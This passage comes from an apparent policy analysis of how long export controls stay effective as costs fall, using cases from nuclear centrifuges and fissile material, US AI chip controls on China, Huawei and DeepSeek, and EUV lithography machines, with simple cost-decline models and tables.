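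### Do export controls deserve more credit?

Kemp's fourteen countries may be a poor guide to the states that worry other governments most. Several of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, such as Italy and Sweden, were industrial democracies that never built weapons. States that wanted a bomb tended to get help. Pakistan built its enrichment plant from designs that Khan had copied while working for Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium. Iran and Libya bought from Khan. Iraq turned him down, fearing a sting operation, and its centrifuge program floundered until several disaffected German engineers joined it. Kemp could answer that these states took help because it was available. But if they could have managed alone, it is odd that so many took such risks to get help.

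Defenders of controls also argue that having to buy in secret exposes a state's program. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2013) discussion of Hymans's work, Kamel drew foreign scrutiny to Iraq's centrifuge program by relying on black-market suppliers to make up lost time. Hymans says these purchases were so blatant that even the least alert watchdogs had noticed by the end of the 1980s. South Africa built its bombs in secret, but American intelligence followed the program in reasonable detail.

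The record after that is worse. Iran's centrifuge program ran for more than 15 years before outsiders revealed it in 2002. In July 2008, according to Physics Today, there were reports of traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents but no evidence of an enrichment plant. In November 2010 North Korea showed a modern enrichment plant to the American metallurgist Siegfried Hecker and two colleagues. Centrifuge plants are small and use little power, which makes an undeclared one very hard to find. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control analyst, said at a Wilson Center event that the programs linked to Khan went unnoticed partly because, until the mid-1990s, most Western experts had thought centrifuges too complex for such countries.

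Controls can still slow a program down. Jenkins reads Kemp as accepting that they make the work more arduous, because a state that has to develop centrifuges itself must also find and fix the faults. Kemp told MIT News that technology barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse. On that view, the same control delays a well-run program briefly but may end a badly run one. Neither Kemp nor Hymans says how many years controls add, and the cases are too few and too different to support an estimate.

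### What has held, if the control expired

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Under the cost model, the control on basic centrifuges expired in the 1980s. If that control had been the main thing holding states back, the number of nuclear states should have risen quickly afterwards, but only North Korea has joined since then. Supporters of controls say a working system would produce this result, while Kemp says a system that most states could get around cannot be the reason for it.

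Jenkins credits the NPT with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He writes that only nine states are known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining it, and that all but Iraq and Syria abandoned that work well short of a weapon. His count is hard to reconcile with North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The rest of the pattern is more convincing, and Jenkins thinks it reflects a shared interest, because members are safer when the treaty also binds their neighbours.

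Explanations based on motive are hard to test, because one can always say that a state that never built a bomb didn't want one badly enough. Some analysts think projects fail because leaders lose interest, but Hymans argues that leaders lose interest because their projects are failing. If he is right, a control that slows a project also weakens the wish to continue it, and nobody can neatly separate the effects of controls, management and motive. The NPT affects several of these factors at once, since its inspections raise the risk of getting caught and membership gives states a reason not to try.

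Motive also has no rate of decline to put into a formula. India's nuclear test in 1974 spurred Pakistan's weapons program, although the cost of enrichment had not suddenly changed. Kemp worried in 2014 that the crisis in Ukraine would lead other governments to rethink the value of nuclear weapons. Restraint that depends on motive can last for fifty years and then fail in a month, and a government relying on it would see no warning in the price of a SWU.

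The restraints Kemp describes (alliances, trade and reputation) work on governments. A private group has no treaty to honour and little trade to lose, so the remaining obstacles are money, skill and organisation, along with the separate controls on enriched uranium.

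## The view that denial speeds up the target's own progress: chips for China

The formula for useful life assumes that the target's costs fall at the same rate with or without a control. Many critics of export controls argue instead that a country that can no longer buy a technology will put more money and talent into making its own, so its costs will fall faster. Given enough time, the target could end up better off than it would have been without the control.

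Economists call the underlying effect induced innovation, meaning invention prompted by a shortage or high price of something producers need. John Hicks proposed it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), arguing that when one input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* describes two opposing effects. A price effect encourages inventors to get more out of the scarce input, while a market-size effect encourages them to develop technologies that use the plentiful one, because those have more potential customers. The price effect is stronger only when the two inputs are poor substitutes.

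Both effects could be at work in China. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and US rules have kept its best ones from Chinese buyers since 2022. The price effect would push Chinese developers towards AI models that need less computing. The market-size effect would push engineers to improve Chinese chips, since every company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips is a possible customer for Huawei, the electronics company leading China's effort to replace them.

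### When a control starts to lose time

Suppose that a control multiplies the target's cost by m but raises the yearly rate of decline from g to h. After t years the capability costs m × C₀ × e^(−ht), against C₀ × e^(−gt) without the control. The two costs are equal after

t = ln(m) / (h − g) years.

A control that raises the cost of a capability but makes that cost fall faster eventually leaves the target ahead of where it would have been. If the control makes the capability ten times as expensive and raises the continuous annual rate of cost decline from 0.4 to 0.7, the cost with the control drops below the cost without it after 7.7 years. By then the cost without the control would have fallen about 22-fold. The control therefore delays a target that could afford the capability after a smaller fall from the original cost, and helps one that needs a larger fall.

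| Cost today, as a multiple of the target's budget | Wait without the control | Wait with the control | Effect of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 years | 4.3 years | 2.5 years later |
| 5 | 4.0 years | 5.6 years | 1.6 years later |
| 22 | 7.7 years | 7.7 years | none |
| 100 | 11.5 years | 9.9 years | 1.6 years earlier |
| 1,000 | 17.3 years | 13.2 years | 4.1 years earlier |

The crossover time depends heavily on how much the control speeds up the decline. If h is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the crossover comes after 23 years, and few governments plan that far ahead. The speed-up may also start late, because chip factories take years to build, and a three-year lag moves the crossover from 7.7 years to 10.7. If the faster rate lasts only five years before the old one returns, the target makes up a factor of 4.5 of the tenfold increase and never reaches the crossover.

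*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, and very lenient ones let the rival keep getting around them. In the crossover formula, a stricter control raises m, which delays the crossover, and may also raise h, which brings it forward. Stricter controls are more likely to backfire only if the effect of raising h is larger.

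### Cotton, satellites and rare earths

The best historical evidence that shortages redirect invention comes from the American Civil War, which cut off most of British mills' supply of Southern cotton and forced them to switch to lower-quality Indian cotton. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, found that the switch led British inventors to develop technologies that made Indian cotton more productive. The new machinery made Indian cotton more valuable, so its price relative to other cotton recovered even though much more of it was now available.

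This is close to a natural experiment, since British inventors didn't cause the war. It fits the market-size effect, because inventors worked on the input that was still available. But Britain already led the world in textile machinery, so its engineers only had to adapt what they knew, while China had no such lead in advanced chips in 2022.

In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as munitions, amid the worries about China that also produced the Cox committee's report. A satellite with controlled American parts then needed a munitions licence, so the European manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space developed one without them. A Chinese rocket launched such a satellite, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. A law of January 2013 let the president relax the rules, though not for China. The control cost American companies sales, but China got its satellite from Europe, so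 the case is an example of foreign availability and gives little evidence about whether Chinese engineers progressed any faster.

China has also imposed such a control itself, restricting exports of rare earths in 2010 after a diplomatic dispute with Japan. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, batteries and lasers, and the prices of some rose by as much as 4,500%, according to NDTV. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) used data from nearly 30,000 patents to compare industries that depended heavily on rare earths with industries that did not. The more exposed industries increased both their rare-earth innovation and their exports relative to the others. In a model fitted to the data, the new technology made up for the economic losses the restrictions caused.

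Rare earths have few substitutes, so this is the price effect, in which manufacturers learned to do more with the scarce input. The result compares more exposed industries with less exposed ones, so it doesn't show how much innovation rose overall. The target of a control can also innovate a good deal and still need the supplier. NDTV reports that China still produces over 90% of the world's rare earths, about fifteen years after the restrictions.

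### Patents and companies in China

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) measures dependence by checking which countries' research articles contain the phrases used in Chinese patents. Across technologies the US government treats as critical, the share of phrases found in Chinese articles rose from 2% in 2000 to 24% in 2025, while the share found in American articles fell from 31% to 18%. By 2025, Chinese research had become a more common source than American research in several fields, including semiconductors and AI. This trend began more than twenty years before the 2022 chip controls, so they cannot be its main cause, though they may have sped it up.

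Research on individual companies has produced mixed results. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites some of it, including an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. That result helps answer the complaint that controls deprive chipmakers of research money, but it doesn't show that anyone sped up. A Hoover Institution review found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. If so, those controls had a small m, and the Soviet Union had little reason to respond.

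Huawei is the clearest company-level case. The United States began restricting its suppliers in 2019, and in 2020 stopped foreign factories from making its advanced chips with American tools. *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives the company's account. Huawei launched its Kirin 9000 phone processor in 2020, then lost its supply, and phones with Kirin chips returned only in August 2023. The company reports shipping more than 100 million devices with them since then.

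Analysts who took the 2023 phone apart found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the processor on a process about one generation behind the one used for the 2020 chip. The denial of this slightly older capability therefore lasted about three years. It also gave SMIC a demanding customer that had previously bought from Taiwan, which is how the market-size effect should work. Engineers need years to prepare a processor for mass production, so the 2019 and 2020 restrictions, and earlier investment, contributed more to the phone than the rule of October 2022, which came only ten months before its release.

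### The chip controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its flagship chip whose links to other chips were slow enough to meet the limits. A year later, the department's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) covered the H800 too, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024, according to the law firm Covington (2024), the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data.

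The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 to build V3 and R1, two models that startled the industry, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, which leaves out earlier research and experiments. Its engineers had worked hard to reduce the traffic between chips, which the rules had limited. A Brookings Institution commentary from January 2025, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use scarce computing more efficiently.

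DeepSeek is weaker evidence for that claim than it looks. The H800 was legal when the company bought it, so the models show what good engineers can do with a slightly weakened chip, a much milder restriction than having no chips. Developers everywhere try to save computing because they can use what they save to build better models. DeepSeek also published its methods and released V3 and R1 as open-weight models, so its American rivals, who had more chips, could use the same ideas.

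Shared efficiency gains weaken controls in another way. If the controls led DeepSeek to find savings sooner and everyone then adopted them, the cost of a given AI capability fell faster for everyone, including small groups that the chip rules never mentioned. That does little harm to a control meant to keep a rival behind the frontier, but it could badly weaken one meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach.

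Chinese developers may not have had to rely on weaker chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a November 2026 post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If he is right, these companies' recent progress is stronger evidence of leaks in the controls than of innovation under scarcity.

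### What Huawei can make

Huawei plans to release a new generation of its Ascend AI chips every year until 2029, roughly doubling computing power each time. It has moved the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, is one of the few measures on which Huawei's published plans can be compared directly with Nvidia's. The Huawei and Nvidia figures in the table come from *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

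| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | current |
| Ascend 950DT | 4.0 | current |
| Ascend 960 | 9.6 | planned for 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | 14.4 | planned for 2028 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 8.0 | current |
| US limit for case-by-case review of sales to China | 6.5 | since January 2026 |

If Huawei keeps to this plan, its 2027 chip will have more memory bandwidth than any chip the United States is currently willing to consider selling to China. That would be an argument for raising the limit, much like the one computer makers made in the 1990s. But bandwidth is only one part of performance, and Huawei hasn't yet delivered the chip.

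The number of chips Huawei can make is a bigger problem for this view. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027. Huawei's capacity could still grow over that period. If Nvidia's doubled each year, for example, Huawei's would rise by about two-thirds over the two years, even as Huawei fell further behind.

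Memory seems to be the tightest bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei designs its own but won't say who produces it. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, plans to start producing high-bandwidth memory. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) cites a Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips work, compared with about 70% at the South Korean leader, SK Hynix. Other things being equal, CXMT must process 2.3 to 3.5 times as much silicon as SK Hynix for each working chip.

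Prices also reflect the shortage. According to Inc. Russia, Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, blaming a lack of components. In Hanlon's cotton case, by contrast, a rising price for the substitute showed that inventors had made it more useful. If computing power per chip doubles every year, a 60% price increase cancels about eight months of gains in computing power for the money.

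Chinese developers are dividing their work between Huawei and Nvidia chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. The leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training. Huawei hopes to close the gap by linking up to 100,000 chips into one cluster, but using many weaker chips in place of fewer strong ones puts more strain on its limited production.

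### Washington loosens, Beijing holds back

American policy on selling weaker chips to China has changed several times. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer, but the expected orders never came. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra.

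The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15, 2026. Officials now review licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance, which combines its speed with the precision of its calculations, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. Exporters must also show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and that China and Macau will get no more than half as many of a given product as American customers have received.

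The two performance limits are fixed numbers, so they will become outdated as the MTOPS limits did. The volume limit will become outdated more slowly because it moves with US sales. It also fits a frontier target, since the bureau said it wanted to ensure that China's computing capability would not exceed America's.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that shutting American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. In terms of the formula, both men were willing to accept a smaller m to keep h down, because Chinese companies that use Nvidia's chips and software have less reason to pay for Huawei's improvement.

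Beijing has responded by limiting the imports itself. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, nearly four times as many chips as DeepSeek plans for Inner Mongolia. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 and that companies should prefer Chinese processors for running models. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping them without saying why.

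Chinese officials seem to believe in the market-size effect, and they are deliberately creating it by reserving part of the market for Chinese chipmakers. Companies that need computing power are paying for this. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), about three times its price a year earlier. US rules can't explain most of the increase, because Washington was making the chip easier to sell during that year. Beijing's restrictions and strong worldwide demand for AI chips both contributed.

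Chinese buyers have other sources too. The rules limit how powerful each chip can be but not how many a company can buy, so ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were able to order more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. Chinese companies also rent computing abroad. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

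In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this renting, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule requires a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

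### How much of China's progress did the controls cause?

The Chinese government was funding chip independence long before October 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of about 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. Each fund was larger than the one before, so the size of the third could reflect the controls, the existing trend or both. The long rise in the patent study is hard to interpret for the same reason.

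This greatly affects the crossover. In the example, costs fall at 0.7 a year under the control, compared with 0.4 before it. If new subsidies would have raised the rate to 0.6 anyway, the control accounts for only 0.1 of the increase, and the crossover moves from 7.7 years to 23. Nobody has measured h − g for Chinese chips well enough to choose between these figures. Before-and-after comparisons cannot do so, because they don't show how fast costs would have fallen without the controls.

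Beijing's treatment of the H200 partly tests this view. If American denial were the main reason for China's push, the push should have weakened when Washington allowed the sales, but Chinese officials kept the chips out. Defenders of the controls can argue that this proves China wanted independence whatever Washington did. Critics can reply that the earlier bans made Beijing distrust American supply, and that lifting a ban does not restore that trust. If the critics are right, a government that lifts a control gives up m without getting the old g back. Both readings fit the facts, and on either one, selling H200s now will not do much to slow Huawei.

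A boom in ordinary memory is another cause of progress in China's memory industry. It brought CXMT a net profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss of 5.28 billion a year earlier, as revenue rose to more than eight times its level a year earlier. That profit will help pay for new factories whether or not American controls gave CXMT a reason to build them.

### The case for accepting a later cost

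Defenders of the chip controls can accept both induced innovation and the crossover, and argue that the years before the crossover matter most. In the example, with costs ten times higher at the start, a Chinese developer with a constant budget could buy 82% less computing over the first three years than without the control, and 71% less over the first five. Its total would catch up only after about nine and a half years, almost two years after the crossover in cost, because it would first have to make up the earlier shortfall.

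This defence depends on when advanced AI becomes decisive. If that happens within a few years, the computing power China lost could matter far more than a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. If it takes fifteen years, the control would have helped China. For now, the expected fall in Huawei's capacity relative to Nvidia's and the continued use of Nvidia chips for training support the defenders.

Leaks weaken the defence more than the crossover does. How far a control raises costs depends on how well officials enforce it, while the target's response may depend mostly on how threatened it feels. Smuggling, rented computing and compliant chips could reduce the effective m from 10 to 3 without making Beijing any less determined. With the same rates of decline, the crossover would then come after 3.7 years instead of 7.7. A strict rule with weak enforcement could therefore do worse than a tight control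 or none, because it gives the target a reason to build its own industry while still letting it get chips to train on in the meantime.

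## The view that controls last when placed on inputs that stay expensive

Huawei can design competitive AI chips but struggles to make enough of them, partly because no Chinese company can buy the machines that print the finest circuits. American officials began working to keep those machines out of China in 2018, and none has been sold there, while the limits on finished chips have needed repeated revision. Most of what goes into a dangerous capability gets cheaper, but one input may not, and this example suggests that a control on that input can outlast a control on the finished product.

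### Why the total cost stops falling

Suppose a capability needs two inputs. The cost of one, V, falls at the rate g, and the cost of the other, F, stays the same. After t years the capability costs

C(t) = F + V × e^(−gt).

The second term shrinks towards zero, but the total never drops below F. An actor whose budget B is larger than F can afford the capability after T = ln(V/(B − F)) / g years. An actor with less than F can never afford it, however cheap the other input becomes.

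In the running example, a $100 million capability gets three times cheaper every year. If $1 million of that pays for an input whose price doesn't change, the total falls to $12 million after two years, $2.2 million after four and $1.14 million after six, then barely falls further.

| Actor's budget | Wait if the whole cost falls | Wait if $1 million of it never falls |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |
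| $2 million | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| $1.1 million | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | never |

The fixed-price input makes almost no difference to the richest actor but stops the poorest one. Making the input whose price is falling ten times as expensive adds 2.1 years to each wait, but the same increase for the fixed-price input raises the minimum cost to $10 million, which shuts out every actor in the table for as long as their budgets stay the same.

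Budgets grow, though. If the actor with $100,000 doubles its budget every year, it can afford the technology after 4.3 years instead of never. If its budget grows 5% a year, that takes about 47 years. The calculation also assumes that nothing can replace the fixed input.

A government still has to find such an input and be able to guard it. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) uses the term "high-walls" for products that a government can realistically track. Like the early supercomputers, these products sell in small numbers and need their makers' support. They also carry serial numbers, come from few suppliers and are often too large to move unnoticed.

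The same search can be applied to the parts of a single machine. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, looked at which parts of a supercomputer would be hardest for Russian engineers to get. Intel's iPSC/860 used processors, memory and disks that anyone could buy, and tens or hundreds of the processors would fit in a suitcase. But the chips that passed messages between the processors were custom-made, and Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the system software, without which the hardware was "all but useless". A control on the custom chips or the software could therefore outlast one on the processors. Machines built from transputers, British microprocessors with built-in communication links, had no such custom chips to control.

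### Fissile material

Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction, is the usual example of a bottleneck input. The Brookings Institution's *Atomic Audit* (1998) put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $1.9 billion. More than 80% of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the material, and about 4% to Los Alamos, which designed the weapons.

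Design knowledge spread much more easily than fissile material did. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and it judged their design credible. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge shows that a credible design is not enough to build a working weapon, but the experiment suggests that secrecy about designs was already a weak control.

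Controls on material are easier to check than controls on knowledge. Someone can copy a drawing without removing the original, so the copying may go unnoticed. Fissile material has to be made in a large physical process, because it doesn't occur in nature in usable form, and any kilogram taken from a plant is missing from its stock. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can therefore measure what a declared plant holds and compare it with the plant's records.

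Cost explains less about why nuclear controls have lasted than the two-input model suggests, because centrifuges made enriched uranium much cheaper to produce, at least for states. The cost argument is stronger for private groups, but mainly because governments own or supervise nearly all of the material and don't sell it to them. A group that could pay for a small centrifuge plant would still need engineers, uranium and years of uninterrupted work.

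Three developments could weaken this barrier:

- An enrichment method that was cheaper, smaller and harder to detect would make production easier to hide.
- If more countries enriched uranium or separated plutonium for civilian reactors, more sites would hold the material or be able to make it.
- Someone could steal or sell material that already exists. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world has more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and over 500 tonnes of separated plutonium.

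A collapsing government could therefore weaken the control more than decades of cheaper technology. This was the fear when the Soviet Union broke up, and the United States responded by reducing the supply of weapons uranium. Between 1993 and 2013 it bought reactor fuel that Russia had made by diluting 500 tonnes of it.

### Lithography machines

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows the finest patterns. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all commercial EUV machines.

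The machines have become more expensive with each generation. *Chip Wars Update*, an opinion newsletter by kdwalmsley, gives a value of $150 million for the shipment to China that the Dutch government cancelled under American pressure. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) puts the price at around $250 million. In 2024 ASML quoted about €350 million ($380 million) for its newest type, high-NA. But newer machines process more silicon per hour, so the cost per chip has risen less than these prices suggest.

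China could easily afford EUV machines. CXMT's profit for the first nine months of 2026 would buy more than 70 at $250 million each. But ASML is the only seller and has never sold one to a customer in China, and the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block such sales in 2018. The relevant cost is therefore that of developing the machine from scratch. ASML spent billions of euros doing so, and took 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019.

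China has begun that work. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team had used parts from older ASML machines, but it struggled to obtain optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

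Two Chinese start-ups announced light sources in late 2026. Langdao Silex claimed an output of more than 15 watts and expects a commercial product in three to five years. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* puts the commercial requirement at roughly 500 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that nobody has verified Langdao's figure, and that the company seems to measure power at a point in the system that makes its output look better than ASML's method would. EUVIC Optics, which also has a prototype, raised about $7 million in November, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. That is about 3% of the price of one ASML machine.

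Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China's announcements of progress may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. The experts' forecast conflicts less with the 2030 date than it seems to, because a prototype that prints a few working chips is still far from a machine that a factory can run all day.

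ASML's history gives a rough check. In 2012 its early machines had light sources of up to 11 watts, about what Langdao claims now, and commercial chips followed seven years later. At the same pace, China's would arrive in about 2033. That date is optimistic because ASML already had the rest of the machine in 2012, but unlike ASML, Chinese engineers know that the technology works and can study existing machines. If the first Chinese EUV chips do appear in 2030, the control will have lasted 12 years, compared with at most two years for the 7,000 MTOPS limit on computers.

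China is further along with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type. The Dutch government has restricted only some of these, and Chinese chipmakers buy many from ASML. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai has started producing advanced DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. These machines still need testing and remain far behind ASML's. Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* relays the maker's claim that its simpler machines have already processed more than 10 million silicon wafers.

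The DUV work also shows that one bottleneck can depend on another. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If the report is right, controls on complete machines depend partly on how well Europe tracks lenses.

### Three ways an expensive input stops binding

Chipmakers without EUV can expose the same layer of a chip several times with a DUV machine, building up a fine pattern from coarser ones. SMIC made the processor for Huawei's 2023 phone this way and has since moved closer to the next generation of chips. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the lithography expert Chris Mack explains that, by the industry's rule of thumb, three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and EUV is cheaper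 than four or more.

The cost of the substitute therefore limits how much a control on the input can achieve. Denying EUV adds little to the cost of a chip that can be made without it using three exposures per layer. It adds much more as patterns get finer, because they need more exposures and each one adds defects. Mack doubts that the two most advanced generations, 3 and 2 nanometres, can be made economically without EUV. So the control is a serious obstacle only for the most advanced chips.

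Fissile material can also be produced without enrichment. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor, so a control on enrichment alone would not have stopped it.

A country under controls may turn to designs that need less of the controlled input. Soviet factories could not reliably make chips with more than about 30,000 transistors when Western ones were putting over a million on a chip. Soviet designers concentrated on machines that split work among many slow processors, and users developed methods that made up for weak hardware. Goodman and colleagues, a joint team of Americans and Russians, reported that the Russian members considered this very successful for high-priority tasks. Those members had helped to build the Soviet computer industry, so they were judging their own work, and the industry as a whole still fell behind.

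The American memory maker Micron is better evidence, because its products competed on the open market. It built one generation of memory chips entirely with DUV and matched rivals that used EUV on many layers, partly by designing the chips around the machines it had. Memory chips are repetitive, so this is easier for them than for processors. But Micron later adopted EUV and says this helped it fit over 30% more data on each wafer, so good design only delayed its need for EUV.

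Buyers can delay the effect of a control by stocking up before it starts. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV machines or face unilateral enforcement. CXMT and YMTC, China's main memory makers, already have enough of the machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on sales would do little to either company until about 2029, and a long public debate gives other companies time to stock up too.

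Servicing is harder to stockpile. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips made in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. A control that relies on a single supplier is easy to enforce, but the foreign government that oversees the supplier can block it. The bill would ban servicing too, but the Dutch government formally rejected it in November 2026. ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China, and the Dutch fear that the bill would speed up China's own development.

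### Limits that move

Most items on a control list have no such bottleneck, and their costs keep falling. For these items, a government can review the limit regularly and adjust it, tie it to the market, or let it expire unless someone renews it.

A review is the simplest method, and it lets officials weigh new threats as well as new products, but it is slow. The National Academies subpanel wanted a review of technology trends at least every three years. If computing power doubles every 15 months, a limit that was right at one review will be about five times too low by the next. Yearly reviews, which the Stanford team recommended in 1995, would cut that factor to 1.7 if officials acted on them. Officials did not do so with the limit set in 1996.

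Indexing removes that dependence on officials. In 1991 the American government still treated any computer above 100 million operations per second as a supercomputer, and experts expected desktop machines to pass that level within the year. The National Academies subpanel warned that the number of sites to police would jump from a few hundred to tens of thousands. It urged the government to consider controlling only the most powerful few percent of machines, whatever their speed. It also proposed lifting controls on any product that met six of eight tests for a commodity, such as a price below $25,000 and a million units produced.

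Such a limit always covers some computers, but it eventually stops denying buyers any fixed capability. Suppose the fastest computer on sale runs at 100,000 units, the limit is a tenth of that, and a particular weapons calculation needs 20,000. If the fastest computer doubles in speed every 15 months, so does the limit. It reaches 20,000 after 15 months, and from then on anyone may legally buy a machine that can do the calculation. After five years the limit is eight times what the calculation needs. The limit stays up to date throughout, and it serves a frontier target well because it keeps buyers at a tenth of the top speed.

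Indexing a control's threshold to the fastest machine that buyers can get regardless of the rules gives up little, because the government already could not stop them from running the calculations. But if the threshold follows the leading product, it can release technology that buyers still could not get any other way. For example, a rule permitting sales of any lithography machine one generation behind ASML's best would have allowed sales of ordinary EUV machines once high-NA machines arrived, years before China could build its own.

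Automatic expiry, or a sunset clause, reverses the burden of proof. The subpanel suggested that controls expire after ten years for products costing $1 million or more, after two years for those costing $4,000 or less, and on a sliding scale in between, though agencies could appeal. These terms look long given the subpanel's own example of Sun workstations, whose price per unit of computing power fell more than 13-fold between 1985 and 1990. At that rate, the power of a $1 million computer would cost less than $6,000 when its control expired ten years later.

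*Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009), a National Research Council report from a committee led by the computer scientist John Hennessy and the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, also recommended sunset rules that would remove items from the control lists unless officials could justify keeping them.

A control that still works may lapse because an agency was understaffed or lost an argument. Wrongly renewing a control loses exporters some sales, but the government can drop it later. If a control wrongly lapses, restoring it does not recover the machines sold in the meantime. The choice of what to exempt from automatic expiry therefore matters as much as the length of the term. The 1991 subpanel wanted no automatic expiry for the equipment that makes computers, because old equipment stays useful for years and denying it limits a country's ability to build its own industry. It recommended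 that each piece need its own export licence for as long as the equipment lasted.

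## Can the speed of a cost decline be forecast?

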